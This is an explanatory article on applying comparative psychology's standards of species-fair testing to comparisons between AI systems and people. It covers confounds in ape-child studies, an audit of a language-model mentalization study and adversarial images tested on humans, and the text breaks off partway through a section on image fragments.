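# Species-fair comparison of AI and human cognition

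## What makes a comparison between different minds fair

A comparison between two kinds of mind is species-fair when neither side's result depends on limits unrelated to the ability being tested. The idea comes from comparative psychology, which studies how the minds of different animals, including humans, are similar and different. A capuchin monkey, a pigeon and a four-year-old child differ in how they see, how they move and what they want. When one of them fails a puzzle that another solves, the cause may be its vision, movement or motivation, in which case the failure is not evidence about how it thinks. Comparative psychologists have spent decades learning to distinguish these failures from failures of thinking. Since about 2020, several cognitive scientists have argued that comparisons between AI systems and people should follow the same standards.

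### Competence and performance

The basic distinction is between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky separated in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is the underlying capacity that a tester wants to detect, and performance is what the subject does on a particular test under particular conditions. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with everyday speech. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". A listener who easily follows "The dog who bit the cat barked" will get lost if a few more clauses are nested in it, because of limits on working memory rather than gaps in their grammar. An English speaker who understands no Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

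Infants are the classic case of competence hidden by ordinary behaviour. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern, perhaps because they do not know that unsupported objects fall, but perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands. In 1993 Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon published a test that did not depend on hand control. They showed infants of four and a half months scenes in which an object either rested on a surface or hung unsupported in the air, and the infants looked longer at the floating object. Firestone concludes that infants knew about gravity all along. That is a strong reading, since it treats a longer look as a sign of surprise, but after this experiment, dropped toys are no longer good evidence of ignorance.

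Removing an obstacle to performance can also make a failure stronger evidence of a missing competence. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never start to speak, but their vocal tracts alone might account for that. So in the 1970s Herbert Terrace and colleagues taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases, but never the syntax that competent signers use to build new and complex sentences. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this was stronger evidence of a missing competence than the failure to speak.

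Any test result therefore falls into one of four boxes:

| | The subject has the competence | The subject lacks the competence |
|---|---|---|
| The subject passes | True success | False success: the horse Clever Hans appeared to do sums by following its owner's unconscious cues |
| The subject fails | False failure: infants drop toys although they expect unsupported objects to fall | True failure: Nim and the syntax of sign language, as far as anyone can tell |

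A tester observes performance and wants to infer competence. Performance can mislead in two ways, which Firestone calls "performance without competence" (a false success) and "competence without performance" (a false failure). Firestone thinks people who write about AI are much more used to watching for false successes than for false failures.

Auxiliary demands and confounds can make results misleading. An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the competence it is supposed to measure, such as good eyesight, steady fingers or a certain answer format. A confound is a difference in conditions that varies with the groups being compared, so that either could explain the result. For example, if every human gets practice and no machine does, a human lead may come from the practice. Researchers can also disagree about what a success shows. A lean interpretation explains a behaviour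 by simple processes, such as learned associations, cues or memorised answers, while a rich interpretation explains it by a more sophisticated capacity, such as reasoning about what someone else believes.

### Where the term comes from

Researchers were making species-fair comparisons before the term existed. In the 1960s, the American psychologist Duane Rumbaugh tested primates' learning with the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, a standard tray with food wells under small objects. The animal moves an object aside and finds either a reward or nothing. Some of Rumbaugh's animals were far more dexterous than others, so the test risked measuring dexterity instead of learning. Pate and Pate (2018), in *Duane M. Rumbaugh*, describe how he kept rebuilding the tray. In one version, the objects sat in clear plastic boxes, visible but out of reach. In a later one, metal plates and magnets held them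 down, so an animal only had to touch or point, and neither strength nor dexterity could affect its score.

Rumbaugh then went after the scoring. The older method gave every animal the same number of trials on each problem, which favoured any species that happened to catch on to the materials quickly. In 1969 he introduced the Transfer Index, and three years later Rumbaugh, Bell and Gill, in *Two discrimination test apparatuses for primates*, described its purpose as a "more equitable" study of complex learning across species. The animal chooses between two new objects, one of which always earns a reward, and goes on choosing until it reaches a set accuracy, usually 67% or 84%. Then, without warning, the experimenter switches the reward to the other object and gives 11 more trials. The first of these does not count, because the animal cannot yet know about the switch. The score is

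Transfer Index = accuracy after the switch ÷ accuracy before it.

Rumbaugh's index divides an animal's accuracy after the switch by its accuracy before it, so an animal that falls from 84% correct to 42% scores 0.5. A species with weak eyes or clumsy hands may need more trials to reach 84%, but it then begins the second phase at the same accuracy as the others. The division cancels a handicap only if the handicap affects both phases equally. Even so, the index has revealed differences between species that are hard to explain by eyesight or dexterity. According to Whitham, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Does Joystick Training Facilitate Relational Learning?*, more learning before the switch, to 84% correct instead of 67%, improves the later performance of apes and some monkeys but worsens that of smaller-brained monkeys and of prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. By 2018, "species-fair"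 had become the usual description of Rumbaugh's procedure.

Rumbaugh tried to bring different animals to an equal starting point. Thomas, in *The Assessment of Primate Intelligence* (1982), doubted that truly equal conditions were attainable and proposed the more practical aim of adapting the sensory, motor and motivational side of the test to suit each species. Thomas therefore held that the number of trials an animal needs should not count against it, because an animal that eventually meets the criterion has the capacity in its repertoire. This makes comparisons safer but narrower, since they can establish what a species is able to learn and little about how fast it learns.

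Firestone takes the expression "species-fair" from *Species of Mind*, a 1997 book by the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff. In *Consciousness and Self in Animals*, Bekoff (2003) applied it to the mirror test, one of the best-known experiments in the field. An experimenter puts a red spot on the forehead of a sedated animal and later lets it look in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches the spot on its own head, as some chimpanzees do. Bekoff objects that many species do not naturally reach for their heads, that gorillas tend to avoid eye contact, and that many animals recognize one another mainly by smell or sound. Failing the test therefore does not show that an animal lacks a sense of self.

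Bekoff also does not think that passing the mirror test settles whether an animal is self-aware. Gordon Gallup, who invented the test, favours a rich reading, in which a chimpanzee that passes is aware of itself. The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposes a leaner one, in which the chimpanzee only has to match how its body feels as it moves with how the moving body in the mirror looks.

Dogs are an obvious candidate for a better-suited test, one based on smell. Over five winters, Bekoff moved patches of urine-stained snow and watched how a companion dog, Jethro, responded to them. Jethro sniffed his own patches differently from those of other dogs. A later study, *Smelling themselves*, tested the idea in the laboratory with an "olfactory mirror". Dogs spent longer on their own odour when it had an added scent than when it did not. They also spent longer on this modified odour than on the added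 scent by itself, so novelty alone does not explain their interest. What these results imply about a dog's sense of self is still open to argument, as Bekoff acknowledged of his own, but both tests rely on something dogs do readily.

### Why the same test can be an unfair one

In *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, Parrish and Beran (2012) warn that presenting several species with the same task does not amount to "giving the same test". They add that a badly conceived test can handicap one species or unfairly promote another.

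*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020), a review of primate research, sets out three preconditions for a cognitive test. Every subject must be able to perceive the apparatus and tell the stimuli apart, have the motor skills to handle the apparatus easily, and be motivated enough to take part and pay attention.

Even when a task's set-up is identical for every animal, differences in their senses and bodies can affect the results. Among marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, most males are red-green colour-blind and most females are not, so a task with red and green objects would produce a sex difference in "intelligence" that was due only to eyesight. Researchers avoid this by using yellow and blue, or black and white. Marmosets also have claws where most primates have nails, which matters when a task involves picking something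 up.

Low motivation is harder to detect than problems with perception or handling, which a designer can see and fix. In one study, marmosets took a very easy memory test before and after a long series of harder ones. They beat chance both times but did worse the second time, and Schubiger and colleagues suspect that the animals had stopped trying as hard. Small features of a task can also affect performance. Chimpanzees got further with a puzzle box when they could use a finger instead of a tool, and capuchin and squirrel monkeys were better at comparing quantities when offered better food.

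Some scores are still useful. When researchers left out marmosets and squirrel monkeys that needed extra testing time, performance on several tasks stayed the same. Schubiger and colleagues conclude that factors of this kind are a minor source of error once researchers acknowledge and control them. They also point out that perception and handling are easiest to equalise between close relatives, such as two species of monkey. Equalising them between a person and a computer program is much harder.

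If any failure might be the fault of the test, it is hard to show that a species lacks an ability. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that researchers had found no convincing differences in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans, and he challenged the field to demonstrate one. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, suspects that nobody can prove Macphail wrong, because nobody can be certain that every condition suited the species being tested. Firestone, in effect, answers with the case of the chimpanzee Nim. A more accommodating test might one day reveal that chimpanzees grasp syntax, but each obstacle that researchers remove makes it less plausible to blame the test, and at some point a lack of competence becomes the more likely explanation.

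### Bringing the standard to machines

In 2020, Firestone proposed that machines be treated in such comparisons as chimpanzees and infants already are. At the time, researchers often inferred a deep difference between machine and human processing directly from a machine's strange mistake. They also scored machines by how closely they matched people, with little thought for what might prevent a match. One such scheme, Brain-Score, ranks neural networks by how well their behaviour and internal activity agree with data from brains. Firestone remarks that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score and so count as not very brain-like, despite having a human brain.

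Firestone offers three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can limit machines like humans, for instance by passing images through a simulated retina first. They can limit humans like machines, for instance by making people choose from the same fixed list of labels that an image-recognition program has to use. Where equal limits are impossible or pointless, they can give each side a task suited to it. Psychologists routinely do this when they compare species. In studies of reward, rodents may work for water or cocaine, children for stickers and adults for money, because money would not motivate a rat. No single experiment has to use every method. Firestone asks anyone who infers a deep difference from a failure to either remove the relevant constraints or explain why they do not matter.

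Firestone's examples came mostly from programs that label pictures, but much of the current argument concerns large language models, which have different inputs and outputs. The input is a prompt, which consists of a question and any accompanying instructions, examples or documents. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are often pieces of words or numbers, and the model builds its answer one token at a time by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens. Many models now produce intermediate text before they answer, and the reasoning budget is the amount of such text or computation they may use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens the stretch of text a model can take in at once to working memory, and the numerical weights left by training to long-term knowledge. It also distinguishes the model from its harness, the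 software that turns a task into model inputs and model outputs into actions. A model may have a capacity with its harness that it lacks alone, so anyone making a claim about "the AI" has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) makes the general case for studying AI systems the way comparative psychologists study animals. Researchers increasingly give AI systems psychological tests, many of them designed for people, and Voudouris and colleagues worry about two errors: denying a capacity that a system has (under-attribution) and crediting it with one that it lacks (over-attribution).

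One animal example of under-attribution involves dogs and object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and early studies concluded that they could not track hidden objects. Later work found that the container was distracting them, and several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

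Arithmetic offers a parallel for language models. Models of a few years ago often made mistakes with large numbers, which looked like a basic inability to handle quantity. Part of the problem was the way text is split into tokens. A common number such as "100" is a single token, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 is split into chunks that may not line up with the columns used in written addition. When researchers reduced this problem, accuracy rose sharply. Current models can write out their working or use a calculator program, and long addition no longer gives them much trouble. The early failures still show how an auxiliary demand can affect results, and how a human tester who sees ordinary digits could easily miss it.

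Anthropomorphism is the error of attributing human-like capacities to a non-human system without enough evidence. It has a longer history in AI than the opposite error, anthropocentric bias, which is denying a capacity to a non-human system because it fails, or succeeds, in an unhuman way. Van Duijn and colleagues note that researchers are as prone to anthropomorphism as anyone. Someone who tries hard to avoid one error can easily make the other.

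The two warnings can apply to the same experiment. Image-recognition networks of the 2010s sometimes labelled photographs more accurately than people did, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the photographs too slightly for anyone to notice. Voudouris and colleagues treat the collapse as a lesson about over-attribution, because the networks had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture, and their high scores had made them look more human than they were. Firestone, writing five years earlier, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of result. If people can't see the alteration, they never had the chance to be fooled by it, so some of the difference between people and networks may come from the limits of human eyesight.

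## Stating the claim and listing the unequal conditions

"AI matches humans" can mean at least three things. The AI and the humans may get equal scores on a test, share the competence behind those scores, or reach their answers by the same process. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a difference in conditions can invalidate one claim without affecting another. Anyone making or checking a comparison must therefore first write down which claim it is meant to support, then list every condition that differed between the AI and the humans.

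The most modest claim is that a system scored as well on a particular test as a particular group of people, whose measured performance is the human baseline. The questions and the scoring must be the same on both sides. Other conditions can differ, as long as they are stated with the claim. A company that needs to sort invoices may not care that the program had no time limit and its clerks did. Supporting the claim takes enough data to show that the scores are close. A study can fail to find a statistically significant difference because it is small or its results are noisy, and that is not evidence of equality.

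To claim that both sides share a competence, a researcher has to rule out auxiliary demands and confounds, including differences in instructions, practice, time and memory aids. An identical task doesn't do that by itself, as the colour-blind marmosets showed. Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and promises of big team comparative cognition*, describe a compromise that some researchers favour, which is to compare species first on tasks as nearly identical as possible, and then on tasks adapted to each species' needs and preferences. If a gap shrinks on the adapted tasks, the first tasks probably made demands that one side found harder to meet.

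The claim that AI and humans share a process is the hardest to support, because different strategies can produce the same score. Alessandroni and colleagues note that even members of one species can pass the same test in different ways, so researchers should record strategies, errors and biases as well as success. To make these records comparable, researchers need to give the AI and the humans the same information. Someone who has to remember the previous moves in a game will make different mistakes from someone with a written list of them, even if both reason identically. A shared process doesn't require equal scores. A child and an accountant may add up a column of figures by the same method, but the child will make more mistakes.

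### Five confounds in nine studies

Research on apes and children provides a checklist of unequal conditions. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) examined nine studies that had claimed a human advantage in social understanding, such as grasping what another individual can see or what a pointing finger means. For each study, they checked whether the apes and humans differed in five respects: testing environment, preparation for the task, how researchers had selected them, test procedure, and age. They found a difference in 44 of the 45 comparisons.

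The testing environment always differed, with the apes in cages and the children outside them. Preparation also differed, because most of the apes had grown up in institutions, where people didn't point to things, show them or hand them over as they do with children every day. In one of the nine studies, children were significantly better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among people, and when Leavens compared just those two with the children, they did about as well. Two animals are a tiny sample, but averaging them with the other apes had hidden a possible effect of upbringing.

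Researchers recruited the children mainly through advertisements and took whichever apes were available in captivity. One team accepted only infants who already pointed, but had no such rule for its apes. Procedures differed too. In a study by Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, the subject had to choose between two experimenters, only one of whom could see it. The chimpanzees chose by pointing through a hole in a plexiglas barrier. Povinelli and Eddy could not teach the children to point at an experimenter, so the children put a hand on a handprint instead. The children may have done better because their task was easier.

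Povinelli and Eddy's study was also the only one of the nine in the table whose children and chimpanzees overlapped in age. The children were two to seven years old and the chimpanzees four to six. One of the other eight studies compared one-year-old infants with apes aged 6 to 31.

A mark in this table records only that a condition differed, not whether or how much the difference changed the result. Leavens and colleagues picked the nine studies as representative examples, so 44 out of 45 is not an estimate for the whole field. But the table does show that none of the nine studies isolated species as the cause of the gap.

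### Pointing at two metres and at six

One of the nine studies shows how a single line of the audit can matter. *Differences in the Nonverbal Requests of Great Apes and Human Infants* (van der Goot, Tomasello and Liszkowski, 2014) examined whether apes and one-year-olds ask for things in the same way. An infant played a game of dropping balls or walnuts into a toy until none were left. More lay behind mesh, either 0.95 or 1.8 metres away, beside an experimenter who had turned aside. The infant could crawl over or stay put and point. Of 20 infants, nine only pointed, seven only crawled, one did both and three did neither.

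The apes got pieces of banana at one end of a row of cages and could see more banana beside a second experimenter, 6 metres away. They always went over to that banana before asking for it. Van der Goot and colleagues concluded that infants' pointing directs another person's attention to something within their "common ground", what the two already share, while an ape's gesture signals its own attempt to get the food.

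The researchers deliberately set the longest distance that the apes' enclosure allowed, to give the apes more reason to stay where they were. The infants had pointed more than they crawled only when the objects were farther away, presumably because crawling took more effort. By that reasoning, the inequality favoured the apes. But this holds only if distance affects apes and infants alike, and 6 metres is more than three times as far as any of these infants had to go. An ape might, for instance, walk over because it doubts that someone so far away will notice a gesture.

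Leavens and other collaborators later showed out-of-reach food to 166 chimpanzees at distances similar to those in the infant study. About half signalled from where they were, and about half moved closer first, much as the infants had. The University of Sussex's *Apes Point from a Distance* (2015), a summary of this work, argues that there are no grounds for calling an ability uniquely human once a non-human animal has shown it, and that a real species difference becomes plausible only if no amount of training produces equivalent performance.

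The results from the 166 chimpanzees are good evidence against the claim that apes do not signal from a distance. They are weaker evidence that distance caused the original gap, because the two studies used different animals and, as Leavens and colleagues acknowledge, differed in many other ways. To isolate the effect of distance, an experimenter would have to test the same apes at both 2 and 6 metres.

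The similar split also does not show that chimpanzees and infants point for the same reason. Leavens and colleagues doubt that any behavioural result could show this. If it rains, Sue gets wet, but finding Sue wet does not prove that it rained, because she could have got wet another way. Likewise, a child might point because they understand other minds or because they have been rewarded for pointing. Leavens and colleagues apply this reasoning to people as well as apes. Applied strictly, it would rule out inferring a hidden competence from any test. A more usable version is that passing a test is evidence of the competence only to the extent that researchers have excluded other ways of passing.

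### Whether the samples and procedures were at fault

Ten years before that audit, the primatologist Christophe Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), had complained that these comparisons used white middle-class Westerners to represent humans and captives to represent chimpanzees. He argued that neither group can stand for its species, because upbringing changes results within each species. Most Western children pass a standard test of understanding false beliefs by age four. In other studies Boesch cited, most children passed by seven among the Tolai of Papua New Guinea and by nine among the Mofu of Cameroon. Among chimpanzees, those that had lived in isolation failed the mirror test, while others with a richer social life passed.

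Boesch also reviewed 23 recent comparisons of humans and apes, and found that the conclusions went with the procedures:

| Procedure | Studies concluding that humans were superior |
|---|---|
| Barrier between the experimenter and the apes, but not the children | 13 of 16 |
| No such barrier | 1 of 7 |
| Parent present with the child | 11 of 12 |
| No parent present | 3 of 11 |
| Both barrier and parent | 10 of 10 |
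| Neither | 0 of 5 |

A parent's presence could easily affect a child's performance, because a child on a lap can pick up unintended hints, as Clever Hans did. But this comparison may also be confounded, because the studies covered subjects as different as visual search and communication, and barriers and parents may have been more common in the kinds of task that apes find hard.

Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that experimenters had already controlled for most of the procedural threats. Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, gives an example in response to Boesch's objection that children are tested by a member of their own species and apes are not. The same apes that fail a test of understanding false beliefs do well when they only have to tell whether someone knows something, even though the experimenter and the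 kind of set-up are the same. If a human experimenter were enough to make them fail, they should fail both tests. This argument, like Rumbaugh's Transfer Index, depends on the assumption that the handicap affects both tests equally. A distraction that an ape can overcome on an easy problem may still make it fail a hard one.

Tomasello and Call said there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by people, that they have more. Tomasello adds that gorillas and bonobos regularly use tools in captivity but not in the wild. One cross-cultural study of infants and toddlers in three very different settings, two of them outside the industrialised West, found that imitation, pointing and helping appeared at nearly the same ages in each. Tomasello expects culture to matter more as children grow older. Boesch's false-belief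 examples come from children aged four and above, so the two sides disagree less about children than they seem to.

Boesch's evidence rules out general claims about "humans" or "chimpanzees" that rest on one narrow group, unless the researcher can show that upbringing makes no difference to the ability in question. Boesch (2020) made the same objection to conclusions about the chimpanzee mind that Povinelli had drawn from seven captive orphans. Tomasello and Call show that an unequal condition does not necessarily invalidate a comparison if a control condition makes it an unlikely cause of the failure. They do not show that every study had the right control for every inequality. An audit should therefore record the controls as well as the unequal conditions.

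### Auditing a study of people and language models

The same method works on AI studies. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were separate runs of four models: DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced these. Mentalization is the ability to infer what others believe and intend and to use that in one's own choices. The researchers measured it with two games against computer opponents, so they could vary how cleverly the opponent played.

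In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The player earns more by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect, and more by working if it does. The employer is a program that tracks the player's habits, so it easily catches a player who always shirks. It also takes into account what the player has come to expect from it.

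The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs. The first program follows the pattern of past moves. The second picks the move that would beat an opponent playing like the first, and the third picks the move that would beat an opponent playing like the second. A good player works out which kind of opponent it faces and thinks one step ahead of it.

Both sides faced the same opponents under the same payoff rules, and that already puts the study ahead of many. Other conditions differed:

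| Condition | People | Models | Side it probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each choice | 4 seconds in the inspection game, 3 in rock-paper-scissors | No limit | Models |
| Past moves | Had to remember them | Saw a list of the last 10 rounds | Models, for the most part |
| Instructions | Heard that the opponent was a real person; inspection-game points became a cash bonus | Received the rules, recent moves and a question as text, with "cents" for points in the inspection game | Unclear |
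| Names of the choices in rock-paper-scissors | Rock, paper, scissors | J, Q, Z | Unclear |
| Prompting | No advice on how to think | In some runs, a request to predict the opponent's move first | Models, in those runs |
| Opponents in rock-paper-scissors | All three, one after another | One per run | Probably models |

The machines' list of past moves is the most serious inequality, because the task is to find a pattern in what the opponent has done. Sohail and colleagues made the list ten rounds long to approximate human working memory. But a written list doesn't fade, and a person with three seconds to choose has little time to go back over ten rounds. People may have had one advantage, a rough impression of everything that happened before those ten rounds. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest giving people a similar history, or giving the machines a limitation equivalent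 to the human one.

The effect of the new names is harder to judge. Language models tend to favour some of the usual labels over others, and the neutral letters were meant to remove that bias, whereas people kept whatever habits they had with rock, paper and scissors. But people were also playing a game they had probably known since childhood, while a model had to apply the rules to three arbitrary letters.

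The instructions matter because people may think harder about an opponent they believe to be human. An auditor should check the prompts to see what the models were told about their opponents. Sohail and colleagues provide the prompts in their supplementary information.

Runs of one model with one prompt were nearly identical, so the 2,099 agents give a precise measurement of a few systems but are not comparable to 2,099 different people. The human participants did vary, although their ages ranged only from 18 to 36.

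### Which conclusions survive

In the inspection game, these were the average payoffs per round:

| Player | Ordinary prompt or instructions | Asked to predict the opponent first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

Sohail and colleagues report a human average of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 27 points. GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people, and neither did GPT-4.1 when it had to make a prediction first. These results show no clear difference, but they don't establish that the scores are equal. For GPT-5, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of gaps that fits the data reasonably well, runs from a human lead of 0.57 standard deviations, which would be a moderate difference, to a GPT-5 lead of 0.05.

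With ordinary prompts, the other three models earned much less than people did. Time limits and memory cannot explain the gap, because both favoured the models. One extra request raised GPT-4.1 from well below the human average to slightly above it, so the low earnings do not show that the models lacked competence. Without the request, GPT-4.1 chose to work in fewer than 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in fewer than 2%, and their opponent was built to exploit such consistent shirking.

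The improvement is not good evidence of mentalization either. All three models earned more, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance, so something other than accurate prediction must have helped. Across the groups, higher payoffs went with more frequent switching between working and shirking, so the request may have worked partly by making the models less repetitive.

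The claim that the request raised payoffs easily passes the audit. It rests on comparing each model with itself, in the same game against the same opponent, so human time limits and memory are irrelevant.

In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and its results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. These scores support a claim about performance under these conditions, but they don't establish that GPT-5 is better than people at working out how an opponent thinks, because GPT-5 had the list of moves, unlimited time and only one opponent per run. It may well be better, and researchers could test this by giving people the same list and more time, then seeing how much of the lead remains.

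GPT-5 also beat DeepSeek, which had the same list and letters. That comparison is much fairer, though not perfect, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and the researchers ran it with a medium reasoning budget. The result therefore applies to the two systems as they were set up.

Finally, Sohail and colleagues looked for evidence about process. They wrote down several possible strategies as formulas and checked which one best predicted each group's choices. In the inspection game, the winner for both people and GPT-5 was a strategy called influence play. The player keeps an estimate of how likely the employer is to skip the inspection, and revises it after every round:

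new estimate = old estimate + η × (surprise at the employer's move) + κ × (employer's presumed surprise at the player's move)

The two weights, η and κ, differ from player to player. If κ is zero, the player watches the employer but ignores how its own moves affect what the employer expects. A κ above zero means the player is reasoning about the employer's beliefs.

The same formula performed best for both, but it fitted people more closely. When the researchers used it to simulate new games, it closely reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and what they earned. For GPT-5, it underestimated switching, which occurred in 43% of simulated rounds and 53% of real ones. Among people, a higher κ went with more switching and higher payoffs, as the theory predicts. Each language model's runs varied too little for that check to be very informative.

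In rock-paper-scissors, the formula that best described people was one in which the player keeps updating its beliefs about how sophisticated the opponent is. The same formula best described DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt, even though DeepSeek scored well below people. A different formula best described GPT-5, which scored well above people, although the human formula fitted GPT-5's choices about equally well before the penalty for being more complex. These results justify further investigation, but they do not establish that any of the models reasons as people do, because the best of a handful of candidate formulas may still describe a system's behavior poorly.

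### A blank audit table

The table below extends the five questions of Leavens and colleagues to AI studies. Age has no close counterpart in a model, so the table uses the exact version and the date of testing instead. Filling in a separate copy for each claim works best, because an inequality that only needs mentioning when the claim is about scores may invalidate a claim about competence. "Not reported" is an acceptable entry, as is "unclear" in the direction column.

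**Claim:** equal scores / same competence / same process (choose one)

| Condition | People | AI system | Side favoured | Control or follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what took part: sample; model, version, harness and date | | | | |
| Number of separate individuals or systems, and of repeated runs | | | | |
| Form in which the task appeared | | | | |
| Form in which answers had to come | | | | |
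| Instructions, including what each side knew about any opponent | | | | |
| Names and order of the choices | | | | |
| Examples, practice and earlier exposure to the task | | | | |
| Hints or prompts about how to think | | | | |
| Time limit or reasoning budget | | | | |
| Access to past moves, notes and tools | | | | |
| Number of attempts, and feedback between them | | | | |
| Reward or other reason to try | | | | |
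| Order and length of the session | | | | |
| Scoring, and rules for excluding results | | | | |

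## Checking that both sides perceive the same problem

People and an AI can be shown the same photographs and still not work on the same problem, because each can use only what gets through their eyes or its input software. If something essential is lost on the way, the resulting failure can look just like a failure of thought. The audit table's row for the form in which the task appeared may not reveal this loss, since an auditor can truthfully write "the same photographs" under both.

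### Colours, containers and a turning beam

Sometimes the mismatch is easy to fix. Giving the colour-blind marmosets yellow and blue objects did not change the problem, because the animals still had to learn the same kind of rule. Schubiger and colleagues report that researchers tested mouse lemurs, which are nocturnal, under infrared light to suit their active hours.

The dogs that failed the object permanence test could see everything, but the moving container distracted them. Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, describe tests that avoid this by measuring how long dogs look. In one, a screen appears to pass through an object behind it. In another, an object seems to have changed colour or size while behind a screen. Dogs look longer at these events than at ordinary ones, much as infants look longer at objects that float in midair.

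A dog's success can also depend on how the scene looks after the reward has moved. Experimenters hid a treat in one of two identical containers at the ends of a beam, then turned the beam while the dog watched. After a half turn, the scene looked the same as before, but the containers had swapped places, and the dogs failed to find the treat. They succeeded after a quarter turn, which left neither container in an old position. They failed when a barrier hid the quarter turn, so they were not relying on smell. An experimenter who tested only the half turn would have wrongly concluded that dogs cannot follow a hidden object as it moves.

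### An artificial retina

A person and an image-recognition program can receive different input from the same photograph. Human vision is sharp and colourful in the centre and blurred and nearly colour-blind towards the edges, as Firestone points out, while a program can receive every part of a picture at the same resolution. Differences in input matter for adversarial images, which someone has altered to make a program give the wrong label. In a well-known example, a program labels an altered photo of a panda as a gibbon. The alteration is smaller than one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file, so such a file can't store it. A person who looks at the altered photo on an ordinary screen may therefore be seeing the original.

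Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether adversarial images designed with human eyesight in mind would affect people. They put a simple model of the retina in front of ten neural networks to blur each picture more towards the edges, by an amount that depended on the viewer's distance from the screen. Then they searched for alterations that would make all ten networks give a chosen wrong label despite the blur. No pixel could change by more than 32 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for a person to notice but too little to make a cat look like a dog to anyone with time to look.

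Thirty-eight people then sorted pictures into two classes, such as cats and dogs, by pressing one of two buttons. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. The brief exposure caused people to make some mistakes even on clean pictures, so that small effects would show up. It was also meant to cut short the later stages of human vision, when signals travel back from higher to lower brain areas, because the networks had no such feedback.

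An alteration might simply damage a picture, causing people to make more mistakes of every kind. Elsayed and colleagues controlled for this in two ways. First, they turned the pattern of alterations upside down before adding it, which did the same amount of damage but in the wrong places. Second, they gave people only wrong answers to choose from. For example, people might see an aeroplane, altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to call it a cat or a dog. Damage alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other, but people chose the class the alteration was aimed at more often than chance for all three pairs of classes in the experiment.

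When the right answer was available, most people did worse on the adversarial pictures than on either comparison:

| Classes | People less accurate than on clean pictures | People less accurate than with the pattern upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference from the upside-down pictures was clear for the pets and vegetables but borderline for the spiders and snakes.

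Firestone argues that a limit on input explained part of a difference that others had put down to deeper processing. The experiment supports this less directly than it may seem, because the retina was only one of several departures from the usual adversarial setup. The alterations were also large enough to see, they had to work on ten networks at once, and people had very little time to look. Elsayed and colleagues did not test people on images made without the retina, so these results don't show how much it contributed. They suspect it was important, and give as an illustration a single cat picture that looks less like a dog when the retina is left out.

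People with unlimited time generally gave the right label. They may be harder to fool because their visual systems have feedback, or they may be just as easy to fool with some other alteration that attacks designed on networks without feedback miss. The experiment showed that a pattern computed entirely from networks can push human judgments in the direction it pushes the networks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that human and network vision have nothing in common.

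### Fragments chosen for people and for networks

Researchers can add a limit such as blur to a machine, but in other cases the stimuli themselves suit one side. This bias is harder to spot because both sides receive identical pictures. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest fragment of a picture that people can still recognise. They began with ten greyscale images of different objects and made five smaller versions of each, four by cropping and one by lowering the resolution. Whenever people recognised a version, the researchers reduced it again in the same way. About 14,000 people judged 3,553 fragments online. Each person saw only one fragment of each picture, because anyone who has seen a whole aeroplane will more easily recognise its nose wheel.

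Recognition did not fade gradually. At some point a tiny further reduction made a fragment unrecognisable to most people. The size of this drop is called the recognition gap:

recognition gap = share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable fragment − share who recognise a slightly reduced version of it.

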